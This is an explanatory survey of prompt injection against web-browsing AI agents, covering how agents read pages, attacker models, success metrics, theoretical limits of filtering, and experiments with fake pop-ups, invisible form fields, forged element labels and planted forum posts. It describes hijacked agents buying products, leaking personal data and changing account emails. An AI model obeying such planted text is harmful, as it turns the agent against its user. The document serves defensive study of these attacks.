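# Prompt injection against web agents: how injected text changes their actions, and how well the defences work

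## How a web agent reads a page and how planted text reaches it

A web agent is a language model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, typing and submitting forms. A user might ask it to book a flight or summarise the reviews of a kettle, and it visits as many pages as the task needs. Companies now sell such agents as browsers and browser extensions. Web pages often contain text from third parties, such as reviews, forum posts and advertisements, and the model receives this text along with everything else. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means writing text or altering an image to make the model do something its user did not ask for. The usual result with a chatbot is a bad answer, but a web agent may buy something, reveal a home address or change an account.

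### The loop

Software opens a page and converts it into a form the model can take in. The model outputs an action, such as a click on a particular button. The software performs the click, the page changes, and the software passes the new page to the model. This loop runs until the model declares the task done or the agent reaches a limit on the number of steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, a study of injection detectors, write one turn of it as a function, which in words comes to:

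action = f(page, user's request, system prompt, history)

Here f is the model, the system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, and the history, which some agents leave out, records earlier actions. An attacker who plants text changes only the first input. That can be enough because agents combine all these inputs in a single context, and nothing enforces a boundary between them (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*).

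Many agents also keep earlier pages in the context because it helps them complete tasks. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tested agents on WorkArena, a set of 330 office tasks such as filling in forms and ordering items. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completed 55.8% of them with only the current page in view and 58.8% with the previous four pages as well. The security drawback is that a planted sentence the agent met at step 2 is still among the model's inputs at step 6.

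### What the model receives

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark that shows agents the same sites in designs from different eras, lists four ways an agent may receive a page: as HTML, an accessibility tree, a screenshot, or a screenshot with numbered marks.

HTML, the page's source code, is detailed and very long. The accessibility tree, which browsers build for screen readers, is a compact text outline. It lists each element's role ("button", "textbox"), its name and a label that the agent's software adds. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025), who founded a company that runs a browser agent, gives the example of a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but two entries in the tree. Enomoto and colleagues put the average input per step at about 6,700 tokens (word fragments) with the tree and 56,700 with HTML.

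Some agents do better with longer input. GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, completed 55.8% of tasks with the tree and 73.3% with HTML, while the much smaller gpt-oss-20b dropped from 46.4% to 27.6%. Enomoto and colleagues think that strong models benefit from the layout information in the HTML, while weak ones handle the HTML poorly and refer to elements that do not exist. If developers act on this result, the best agents will read more of the source code, which has more room for text that no human visitor sees.

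In the set-up that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes, the model looks at a screenshot of the page and answers with the pixel coordinates of the point to click. This works even where a page has no useful tree, as with spreadsheets and design tools that draw their whole interface as one image. Small targets are harder to click, and Vardanyan reports that models often missed the 24-pixel cells of a calendar in late 2025.

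Numbered marks are one way to avoid that problem. The software draws a numbered box over each clickable element before it takes the screenshot, and the model answers with a command such as "click 5". Some agents receive both the marked screenshot and the tree. In the agent from *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025), the numbers in the screenshot match the labels in the tree. On a page with hundreds of clickable elements, the marks overlap and make the screenshot unreadable.

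The form in which an agent reads a page determines which attacks can reach it. Liu and colleagues sort published attacks by the forms they contaminate. Pixel changes that people cannot notice reach an agent through its screenshots. A form field that a site owner has made almost transparent can appear in the HTML and the tree, but it is missing from the text list of numbered marks. A plainly worded forum post appears in all of them. For that last kind of attack, the choice of form may matter little, and *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a small test of this. On a calendar site, attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 with the tree plus screenshots. Chance could easily explain a gap of that size, but a test with about a hundred runs per condition could have detected only a large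 effect, and no runs used screenshots alone.

### From label to button

An element label is the number, tag or code by which an agent refers to a button, link or field. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a user has asked for a summary of product reviews, and the page has a button for more of them. The software strips the HTML down to a short outline, which lists the button as "Next Page" with label 7. It also records, in a table the model never receives, that label 7 belongs to that button on the live page. The model reads the outline and outputs a request to click 7. The software then looks up 7 in its table and clicks the button.

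The model uses the name "Next Page" to choose an element, but it sends only the element's number back to the browser. If the model matches the right name to the wrong number, the lookup still succeeds and the software clicks whatever the table lists under that number.

Playwright's *Snapshots*, the manual for a widely used browser-automation tool, specifies that each label is unique within one reading of the page and valid until the page changes, after which requests that use it fail with an error. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the equivalent manual for the company's Claude models, has much the same rule. An attacker who wants to name a button in planted text must therefore know its label in advance, and whether that is possible depends on how the software assigns labels. Some agents number them in page order, while others generate them randomly at run time.

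### Direct and indirect injection

The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection by what the attacker controls. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user and types text meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls a resource, such as a document or web page, that the model will process while working for someone else. The victim is then usually the user, who has typed nothing wrong.

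The second term comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that researchers had until then assumed that the attacker was also the person prompting the model. They tested attacks by someone else on Bing Chat, which could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and found that text on the page steered the model even when the user could not see the text. Nobody deploys the models of early 2023 any more. Developers have since trained models to resist planted instructions, and Anthropic also runs classifiers over what the browser returns. The problem is smaller now, but Anthropic still tells developers that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content that conflict with the developer's, and that they should treat everything a page supplies as untrusted.

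Choi and colleagues further divide indirect injection into instruction injection, where the model mistakes page content for a command, and data injection, where it mistakes the attacker's text, such as a forged element label, for trusted data.

### Who plants the text, and what for

The weakest attacker is an ordinary visitor who can post a comment, a review or a product listing. The strongest is the site's owner, who can add pop-ups, insert form fields or alter single pixels. Liu and colleagues also count someone who has broken into the site as an owner. Advertisers fall between the two because they control a slot on other people's pages. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues note in *Mind the Web* (2025) that advertisers can also target their ads, for example at the customers of one bank. *ANGLER* (2026) distinguishes four places for planted content: the ordinary text of the page, a pop-up over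 it, a notice or banner beside it, and an advertising slot. A commenter can normally plant content only in the page's ordinary text.

Researchers disagree about how strong an attacker a study should assume. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) limit the attacker to reviews, ratings and the details that sellers supply. They argue that a test which lets the attacker rewrite the page measures a power that no real reviewer or seller has. That seems right for a large shop, but it is less convincing for an agent that follows search results across the open web, where the attacker may own the page. Greshake and colleagues had already pointed out that attackers could push such pages up the search rankings.

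An attacker's simplest goal is a click on a download or on an advertisement that pays per click. Wang and colleagues, who work with a shopping site, list attacks that make an agent buy things, change or cancel orders, or disclose personal or payment details. Some of their attacks harm someone other than the user. For example, a planted review can steer an agent to a kettle that the buyer is happy with, while a rival seller with a better kettle loses the sale. Changing an account setting can do the most lasting damage. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who gets an agent to replace the email address on a user's Reddit account. Verification codes then go to the attacker, who gains control of the account.

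How much an attacker can get depends on where the agent runs. Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent installed as a browser extension works inside the user's own sessions and inherits permissions granted earlier, including camera and microphone access. An agent that runs in a fresh browser on a remote machine starts without those sessions or permissions, although users may later log in to sites through it.

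### The measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is met. Each study defines that goal differently, enough to affect the results. WASP, a benchmark that plants instructions on working copies of GitLab and Reddit, has two success rates, which *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports separately. The intermediate rate counts every run in which the agent switches to the attacker's task at any point. The end-to-end rate counts only the runs in which it finishes that task, so it is never higher. Wang and colleagues separately measure how often an attack disrupts the user's own task. An attack may succeed while the agent still completes the user's task, which is the case a user is least likely to notice, or it may fail and still disrupt that task.

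The measured effect of an attack also depends on which runs are counted. In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), which trains agents against a learned attacker in a simulated web, the attacker did not request an injection in every run. Compared with runs without an attacker, the final agent's task completion was 23.85 points lower across all runs with an attacker, and 31.88 points lower across only the runs where the attacker requested an injection.

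Utility is the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes correctly with no attack present. An attack success rate means little without it, because an agent that does nothing would have a rate of zero. In the calendar test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent had a utility of 12.5% and an attack success rate of 8.7% with the tree alone. That low attack success rate is weak evidence of resistance, because the agent may well fail at the attacker's tasks for the same reasons it fails at ordinary ones.

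The corresponding drawback of filters and detectors is that they flag some harmless pages. The share they flag is the false-positive rate. Liu and colleagues measure it on 2,707 harmless pieces of text, drawn from the same categories as the attacks (comments, messages, image captions, interface text) so that a detector could not score well just by telling a forum post from a menu. When attacks are rare, even a low rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. If one page in 10,000 carries an injection, a detector that catches every injection and has a 1% false-positive rate will raise about a hundred false alarms for each injection it catches.

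Attackers write fixed attacks in advance, but revise adaptive attacks according to how the defence responds. *MUZZLE* (2026), an automated system that searches for working attacks, reached the attacker's goal in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for WASP's fixed templates. The comparison somewhat favours adaptive attacks because it used only goals for which the search had already found a working attack.

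Rates per step and rates per task are easy to confuse, but they differ greatly. If an agent has a 1% chance of being diverted at each step, independently of the others, its chance of being diverted at least once in twenty steps is 1 - 0.99^20, or about 18%. At the same rate per step, the chance is about 7% over 7.41 actions, the average for clean runs in *AdvSim2Real*, and 14% over 15 steps, the limit that Enomoto and colleagues set. To keep the chance down to 1% over twenty steps, the rate per step would have to be about 0.05%. These figures also depend on what counts as a step. Claude can request several actions in one turn, so clicking in a search box, typing and pressing Enter may count as one step or as three.

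These figures are only a guide, because real steps are not independent and pages without planted text add no risk. A model that ignored a planted review once will probably ignore it again, and if its behaviour never varied, the rate for the whole task would stay at 1%. But one diverted click can also raise the risk by opening a page of the attacker's choosing with more planted text on it. Goals that take several actions are harder to reach than a per-step rate suggests. If an email change needs three diverted steps in a row and the agent complies half the time at each step, the attacker succeeds in one of eight attempts.

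Vardanyan calls even a 1% attack success rate unacceptable for an agent with access to a user's bank, email and company systems, but doesn't say what the rate is measured per. If it is per task, and again assuming independence, a user who gives the agent a hundred tasks in which it encounters planted text has a 63% chance of at least one successful attack.

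## Theory: why the model confuses page text with orders, and what string matching can and cannot do

Choi and colleagues define instruction injection and data injection by comparing what the model does in two situations. They divide the model's input into parts:

- I, the instruction, is the developer's system prompt together with the user's request.
- D_T, the trusted data, is whatever the agent and its tools generate by their own logic, such as element labels, the page's address and the record of earlier actions.
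- D_U, the untrusted data, is text that outsiders can write, such as reviews and comments.
- D_A is the attacker's text.

The sign || means that one text sits inside another, and ≈ means that the model produces almost the same output. The attacker can write only into D_U. In instruction injection,

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U || D_A)) ≈ LLM(I || D_A, (D_T, D_U))

so the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of the developer's prompt or the user's request. In data injection,

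LLM(I, (D_T, D_U || D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T || D_A, D_U))

and the model behaves as if the agent's own software had produced the text. The left-hand side is the same in both equations, because the attacker does the same thing, and only the model's misreading differs.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise kettle reviews. If a planted review tells the agent to buy the kettle and the agent obeys, it has abandoned the user's task for the attacker's. If the review instead contains a fake entry for a "load more reviews" button, with the purchase button's label, the agent may buy the kettle while trying to load more reviews for the summary. A check on whether the agent is sticking to the user's task could catch the first purchase and miss the second.

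The definitions assume an honest site with some dishonest contributors. On a page that the attacker owns, the attacker also names the buttons. They can call a purchase button "Next Page", and the model will click it without having misread anything.

### Why the model mixes them up

A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a standard model, a given token starts with the same vector whether it came from the user or from a web page, as Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Developers therefore put role tags around each stretch of text to mark its source, such as the user or a tool. The model has to learn in training how much weight to give these tags.

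To test how well role tags work, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. The passages were identical, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on real users' messages wrapped in the tag for tool output, where an order planted in a web page would appear. Across four open models, the classifier gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role at most 20%. These models represent text that sounds like a user's in much the same way as text that carries the user's tag.

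This measure also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file while it summarised a web page, keeping the order the same and varying the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the order registered least as user text, and in 70% where it registered most. The surrounding text may also have influenced the agent in ways the classifier does not capture. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters and may not represent the largest commercial ones.

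A model that ignores an order planted in a web page may have recognised it as page content, or it may have recognised a familiar kind of attack. Ye and colleagues think current models mostly recognise familiar attacks. If so, a model can resist every attack in a published test and still obey a new kind of planted order.

### Parsers and near misses

Web developers have dealt with a similar confusion for decades. A shop's website may look up a product by pasting the visitor's search term, between quotation marks, into a command in the database language SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker types a search term containing a quotation mark, which ends the term early, and the database runs the rest as part of the command. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a site to include a script in a page, and other visitors' browsers run it.

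Both attacks target a parser, a program that divides text into commands and data by fixed rules. A parser accepts only exact syntax, so developers can work out which characters are dangerous and escape them, or mark them so that the parser reads them as ordinary text. Databases have a better remedy, the parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the search term so that the database never treats what a visitor types as a command.

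A language model doesn't have a parser's fixed rules. Choi and colleagues found that models often treated an escaped quotation mark as a real one, and also responded to characters that a parser would have rejected. To stop this, a filter would have to remove many different characters, including some that agents need for reading web addresses and file paths.

David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers not to expect a fix like the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. A model predicts the next token from the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data, although it can be trained to favour instructions. The post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges.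 David C recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, because nobody can rule out that the model will be fooled.

### Open and closed sets

A string filter compares a page with a finite list of phrases, but nobody can list every possible wording of an order. One entry can cover many spellings if the software first normalises the text by converting capitals to small letters, replacing look-alike characters with the usual ones and decoding known encodings. But normalising does not turn a paraphrase back into the original wording. The defender can add each paraphrase once it is discovered, but the attacker needs only one that is not yet on the list. David C advises caution about such lists for this reason.

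Lists of suspicious orders also block harmless pages. David C's post, which gives the British government's advice on prompt injection, quotes a stock injection phrase as an example, so a filter for that phrase would stop an agent from reading the post. Such a list also can't catch a forged label, because the label contains no order.

Exact matching works well on a closed set, such as permitted web addresses, where the defender can list every member or test for membership with a fixed rule. If the software lets an agent open only three named shops' sites, it will block a request for any other site, whatever text led the model to make it, because the software checks only the address. This does not protect the agent from reviews that an attacker plants on the three permitted sites.

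Software can also search outgoing text for a known secret, such as the user's card number. This catches a literal copy but not one that the model has encoded, and the software can't check for every possible encoding. It can close part of this gap by blocking all messages to sites that aren't on a permitted list, whatever the messages contain.

Ordinary numbered element labels already form a closed set, but an attacker can still write a number that is in use. Random labels work because the attacker cannot predict them. Choi and colleagues tested labels with six random characters. If each is a lowercase letter or a digit, there are 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, possible labels, so an attacker who fills a page with 1,000 different guesses has about one chance in 2 million of including the purchase button's label. The labels must stay secret, because most of the attacks worked again when Choi and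 colleagues gave the attacker the right one. Random labels also don't protect against a planted order that refers to the button by its visible name, because the model can then find the label itself.

### Is filtering by meaning impossible?

A filter that judged what a text means would not have to list paraphrases. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* that such a filter cannot be perfect. They start from Rice's theorem (1953). If some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. Text given to a model can describe a program, so no filter can correctly judge every text by what the program in it would do. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does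 not strictly apply to real machines. It also does not rule out a filter that blocks everything it cannot verify, but such a filter would block many harmless pages.

Their proof about a model's outputs does apply to texts of limited length. If a filter forbids some outputs, a user can ask the model to write its answer in a reversible code that turns a forbidden text into a permitted one, and then decode it. If coded copies of forbidden texts also count as forbidden, the filter must permit everything or nothing, because any permitted text could be such a copy. The proof requires that the model can apply any code the user describes, that the user can reverse it, and that the filter does not know which code they are using.

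The proof by Glukhov and colleagues is a poor match for a web agent. It treats the user as the attacker, but here the user is the victim and the dangerous text is in the model's input, which Glukhov and colleagues state their proof does not cover. An agent's output is also often a click, which cannot be hidden in code because the browser either presses the purchase button or does not. The proof is more relevant to text that the agent sends out, for example in a form, since the attacker may receive and decode it.

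In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on filtering inputs. They use time-lock puzzles, messages that are quick to write but take a set amount of computing to open. They construct a model that opens such a puzzle and follows the harmful instructions inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot open the puzzle, or even distinguish a text containing one from a harmless text. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that harmless texts are varied enough to hide them.

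Ball and colleagues show that some possible model would defeat every fast filter. They concede that this model may be contrived, but point out that thieves took over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016 through a flaw that had also looked contrived. That is a fair warning about cryptography in general, but to use this method on a web agent, an attacker would need the agent to do a long computation on harmless-looking page text and then obey the answer. The main theorem also does not cover a detector as powerful as the agent, which a company could run if it accepted the cost.

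Pant and colleagues apply the argument to the model itself. They ask how well anyone could tell, from the model's internal representation of a text, whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce representations with identical distributions and 1 if the representations never overlap. A TV of 0.98 would mean an error rate of 1%. Overlap is certain for single tokens as they enter the model, because instructions and web pages share words such as "the". In the later layers, where the representation also reflects context, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap.

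They add that training can cover only a finite number of wordings, so good behaviour on those cannot by itself guarantee good behaviour on the rest. That is correct, but their proof then concludes that the model does fail on some other wording. This does not follow, because a model may respond correctly to a wording that was not in its training.

A system without a guarantee may fail often or hardly ever. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be unable to reliably find the undecidable cases. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks people wrote for a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, although a stronger automated attacker still succeeded against Gemini. The impossibility proofs are compatible with both results, so only experiments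 can show how much protection a defence gives.

### Can a model learn the difference?

In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) devised a test that inserts a small unrelated task into either the instructions or the data. A model scores well if it carries out the task when it appears in the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. None of the models they tested was reliable, but those models are now outdated.

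A year later, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) built the distinction into the model in *ASIDE*. Software can usually identify which text came from outside, so they had it rotate that text's vectors by a fixed 90 degrees. A word on a web page then has a different vector from the same word in a user's request, whatever an attacker types. They trained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for the same models without the rotation. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, and from 45% to 36% on another.

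Pant and colleagues cite this design as an early example of the separation their theorem calls for. Some attacks still succeeded, so marking the source is not enough. The rotation helps the model recognise outside text but does not prevent it from acting on that text.

*LLMON* (2026) keeps the standard architecture and trains models on a markup language that gives instructions identifiers. The models should carry out only the instruction that the prompt calls by its identifier. Two models of about 3 billion parameters reached over 83% accuracy, which the paper presents as evidence that models can learn the separation reliably. But an error rate of up to 17% is high for a test that had competing instructions but no attacker searching for the most effective wording.

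Separating instructions from data also does not stop data injection. A real element label and a forged one are both data, so ASIDE would rotate both the same way. The agent's software generates the real labels, so it could mark them as trusted with a different rotation. Zverev and colleagues say ASIDE could handle more than two levels of trust, but they have not tested this.

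## Experiments with planted instructions, with and without the element label

Researchers usually test instruction injection by planting an instruction in a copy of a website and recording what an agent does when it reaches the page. For the attack to succeed, the text must reach the model, the model must treat it as relevant to the user's task and turn it into an action on the right element, and that action must have the effect the attacker wants.

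*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successful attack on an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o. A user asked the agent to upvote a post on a copy of Reddit, where the attacker had posted a claim that the upvote function had moved, with a link. The agent clicked the link, which led to the user's account settings. There it entered the attacker's email address, saved the change and stopped. The agent kept no memory of earlier pages, so the attacker had arranged for the instruction to appear in its input on the second page too.

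In another run, on a copy of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, a user asked the agent to comment on an issue. The attacker wanted the agent to make the profile public. The agent obeyed a planted order to open the account settings, but then went back to the user's task without changing the profile. By then it had lost the address of the issue, and it never posted the comment.

An attacker who does not know the element labels might have trouble at the third stage, where the agent has to name one particular button. A November 2024 study of pop-ups measured how much the missing label matters.

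### The pop-up study

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, drew fake pop-ups onto the screens that agents received. Each pop-up had a headline summarising the user's request, an instruction to click and an "OK" button. If an agent also received an accessibility tree, the researchers added a matching description to it. They used 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that covers desktop programs as well as browsers, and 72 from VisualWebArena, a set of working copies of websites. They tested agents that received numbered marks plus the tree on both benchmarks, and agents that received only a screenshot on OSWorld alone.

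Five 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where it appeared, averaged over the three set-ups. Rates ranged from 62.1%, for GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, to 100%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with screenshots alone. These rates are out of date because developers have since replaced all five models, but the comparisons between conditions still show which parts of the attack mattered.

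The rate is calculated per step. A click on the pop-up had no effect, so an agent could click it repeatedly until it reached the limit of 15 steps on OSWorld or 30 on VisualWebArena. In a real attack, the first click might open a malicious site, so the share of tasks with at least one click is the more relevant measure. Zhang and colleagues found that this share was usually close to the rate per step, but several times higher when the rate per step was below 20%.

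The agents were responding to the text in the pop-ups, not just to a box on the screen. They clicked blank pop-ups in at most 3.7% of steps, while half-size pop-ups with the same text worked almost as well as the originals. Showing the pop-ups only after the seventh step modestly reduced the click rate on OSWorld, from 93.3% to 80.4% for the screenshot agent and from 91.8% to 88.1% for the agent with marks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the record of earlier, undisturbed actions helped keep the agents on task.

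Pop-ups disrupted longer tasks more than shorter ones. With numbered marks, GPT-4 Turbo completed 52% of the OSWorld tasks without pop-ups and 8% with them. On VisualWebArena, where agents could finish more than half of the tasks within five steps, the same model's completion rate fell from 50% to 43.1%.

The agents wrote out their reasoning before each action, and Zhang and colleagues read 50 of these passages from successful attacks on each kind of OSWorld agent. About nine in ten mentioned the coordinates or label given in the pop-up. Agents with marks often repeated the headline too (62%), while screenshot agents were more likely to mention the "OK" button (52%). In a few cases the reasoning looked normal and only the action was wrong, so a monitor that checked only the reasoning would have missed the attack. For example, one agent planned to click the departure field on an airline's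 site but then clicked where the pop-up had directed it.

Pop-ups tended to fail when the agent had something more obvious to do. If the user had asked a question and the answer was already on the page, the agent usually gave the answer. If the user had told it to use a terminal, it typed commands into the terminal.

### When the attacker lacks the label

In the main test, the attacker knew the user's request, the pop-up's position and, where needed, its label. Real attackers may not know the label, so Zhang and colleagues varied the place the pop-up told the agent to click. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. The table shows the share of steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up.

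| Target named in the pop-up | OSWorld, numbered marks | VisualWebArena, numbered marks | OSWorld, screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact label | 96.1% | 62.1% | not applicable |
| Its coordinates | 91.8% | 49.3% | 93.3% |
| An unspecific "here" | 72.8% | 58.4% | 11.3% |
| A random target | 13.7% | 4.1% | 11.8% |

An agent with numbered marks can supply the missing label itself, because the pop-up gets a number like everything else on the page. The model only has to find that number and output it, even if the labels are random. Replacing the exact label with "here" reduced clicks on the pop-up by about a quarter on OSWorld and by 6% on VisualWebArena.

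On VisualWebArena, planted instructions that said "here" even worked better than those that gave coordinates. A likely reason is that agents there must answer with an element label. The model would have had to translate coordinates into a label, whereas with "here" it only had to read the label off the screen.

A screenshot-only agent has no labels to read, so it must work out the coordinates itself. GPT-4 Turbo was so bad at this that "here" did no better than a random position. The same weakness meant it completed only 18% of ordinary tasks from screenshots alone, compared with 52% with marks. Newer agents click by coordinates, and one that can hit a search box can also hit a pop-up, so the weakness behind the 11.3% probably no longer protects them.

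A wrong label could still keep the agent from completing the user's task. When the pop-ups on VisualWebArena used random labels, the agent completed 34.7% of its tasks, compared with 45.8% when they used the right one. The random labels belonged to real buttons and links elsewhere on the page, and the agent had trouble finding its way back after clicking them.

For agents with marks, not knowing the user's request weakened the attack much more than not knowing the label. Zhang and colleagues had a language model guess the request from the screen's contents and used the guess as the pop-up's headline. The attack's success rate fell from 91.8% to 34.4% on OSWorld and from 62.1% to 8.0% on VisualWebArena. A fake virus warning, which needs no guess, succeeded 58.3% of the time on OSWorld and 1.1% on VisualWebArena. The model can fill in a missing label from its own input, but it is less likely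 to click a pop-up that seems unrelated to its task.

The order was reversed for the screenshot-only agent. When the pop-up gave the coordinates, the agent clicked 53.9% of the time with a guessed request and 90.0% with the virus warning. Zhang and colleagues note that their guesses came from a single simple prompt, and an attacker with a user's profile or browsing history might guess better.

### Warnings in the prompt

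Zhang and colleagues added a line to the system prompt telling the agent to ignore pop-ups, but it made almost no difference. Attack success rates were 95.9% for the screenshot agent and, for the agent with marks, 93.4% on OSWorld and 60.3% on VisualWebArena. The researchers suspect that the models could not tell a pop-up from the rest of the page.

A stricter version also told the agent to ignore any instruction on the screen to click something. This lowered the rates on OSWorld to 52.0% with screenshots and 72.3% with marks, but the rate on VisualWebArena stayed at 60.2%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter version has a drawback, because legitimate pages contain useful instructions about what to click.

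Repeating the warning at every step helped more. The screenshot agent then clicked a pop-up at least once in 16 (32%) of the OSWorld tasks. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the pop-up's instruction slightly without changing its meaning, that rose to 22 tasks (44%), a difference that could be due to chance. Still, they made the change by hand and did not search for the most effective wording.

### Form fields

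*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has more control over the page but knows less about the user. This attacker controls the site's code, perhaps through a contaminated programming library that the site's developers use, but does not know what the user has asked for. The attack adds an invisible form field near a real one, with a short note that looks like ordinary guidance on what to enter. The agent's software lists the fake field among the page's elements, so here too the attacker does not need the element label.

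Liao and colleagues tested 177 steps in which an agent had to enter personal data on saved copies of real pages. With OpenAI's GPT-4V, the agent typed the data into a fake field in up to 70% of the steps. That rate occurred when the fake field was just above the real one, and it fell to 4% when the same design was at the bottom of the page.

More capable models were easier to exploit. Without an attack, the three models in the study, all now obsolete, got 10%, 55% and 78% of the steps right. The highest attack success rates against them were 16%, 49% and 70%, in the same order.

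A harder goal was to obtain the user's entire request, which might include travel dates and a destination as well as an email address. The attack never achieved this with the invisible field. The agent decided what to type from a screenshot and then used the HTML to choose a field, so text that appeared only in the HTML could affect its choice of field but not what it typed. When Liao and colleagues made the text faintly visible, the attack succeeded in up to 16% of the steps. Three different warnings in the system prompt had as little effect as the first warning against pop-ups.

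Evtimov and colleagues object to this kind of test because someone who controls the form on a shop's checkout page can already collect every visitor's card number without hijacking an agent. Liao and colleagues answer that an ordinary attack on the site could not steal a user's full request, because the full request never appears in any form. That is a good defence of the experiment with the full request, but not of the 70% result, which concerns data the agent was about to type into the page anyway.

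### Comments: starting and finishing

In WASP, Evtimov and colleagues allowed the attacker only to post, as an ordinary member of a site can. The attacker could open an issue on a copy of GitLab or write a post on a copy of Reddit, but could not change the layout or add a pop-up. The attacker had 21 goals, such as deleting the user's project or giving the attacker's account owner's rights. Combining these goals with different user tasks and two styles of planted text produced 84 test cases for each agent. The planted text gave the address of a page and a plain description of what to do there, but the agent had to find the buttons itself.

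Agents started to follow the planted instructions in 17% to 86% of the 84 cases, depending on the model and set-up, and achieved the attacker's goal in at most 14 cases. GPT-4o with numbered marks started to follow the instructions in 42.9% of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 3.6%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had the highest rates for both, 85.7% and 16.7%, even though OpenAI had trained it to give content from web pages the lowest priority.

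Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence" because the agents often tried to do what the attacker wanted but clicked the wrong thing. That protects users only while agents make such mistakes, and the models in WASP date from 2024 and early 2025.

As with the pop-ups, attacks worked better when they mentioned the user's task. With a warning about hijacking in its system prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started to follow the planted instructions in 50% of cases when they referred to the task and in 32% when they were generic. For GPT-4o the figures were 22.6% and 7.1%. The warning helped more here than against pop-ups. When GPT-4o read only the tree, the warning cut the rate at which it started to follow the instructions from 32.1% to 16.7%.

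*WASP* reports two rates to distinguish agents that resist an attack from agents that are too clumsy to complete it. *Harness Matters* (2026) instead gives the agent a harmless task that requires the same kind of interaction as the attack. The agent gets credit for a defence only if it completes the harmless task but does not carry out the attack.

### Shopping

Agents were finishing the attacker's task far more often by June 2026, when Wang and colleagues published tests on a copy of an online shop. They ran two agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 1,296 of the 3,168 runs, the attack altered the user's own request. In the other 1,872, the planted text was in material that a seller or reviewer could write. The attack success rate in those 1,872 runs ranged from 41.67% to 68.59%, counting only cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.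 GPT-5 judged the outcomes and agreed with human judges on about 91% of them.

These rates are not directly comparable with WASP's, because many of the attackers' goals were closer to what the user had asked for, and Wang and colleagues had discarded attacks that did not run reliably in pilot tests on other models. But the rates do show that, on a shopping site, agents' incompetence at carrying out injected instructions was no longer much protection.

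Attack success rates also depended on the combination of agent and model, so a model's rate in one agent may not hold in another. In NanoBrowser, attacks succeeded in 41.67% of runs with GPT-5 and 68.59% with Gemini. In BrowserUse, the rates were almost equal, at 52.99% with GPT-5 and 53.85% with Gemini.

Relevance to the user's task made a large difference again. Wang and colleagues took an attack that makes an agent buy the attacker's product and varied only how far its goal was from the user's:

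| The attacker's goal | BrowserUse | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Buy another product of the kind the user wants | 70.83% | 79.17% |
| Buy a product from a different category | 30.56% | 27.78% |
| Do something other than buy | 5.56% | 27.78% |

Diverting a sale is much easier for an attacker than getting the agent to do something unrelated to shopping. Diverted sales are also harder to notice. Attacks aimed at users succeeded in about half of the runs, but the user's own task suffered in fewer than one in five.

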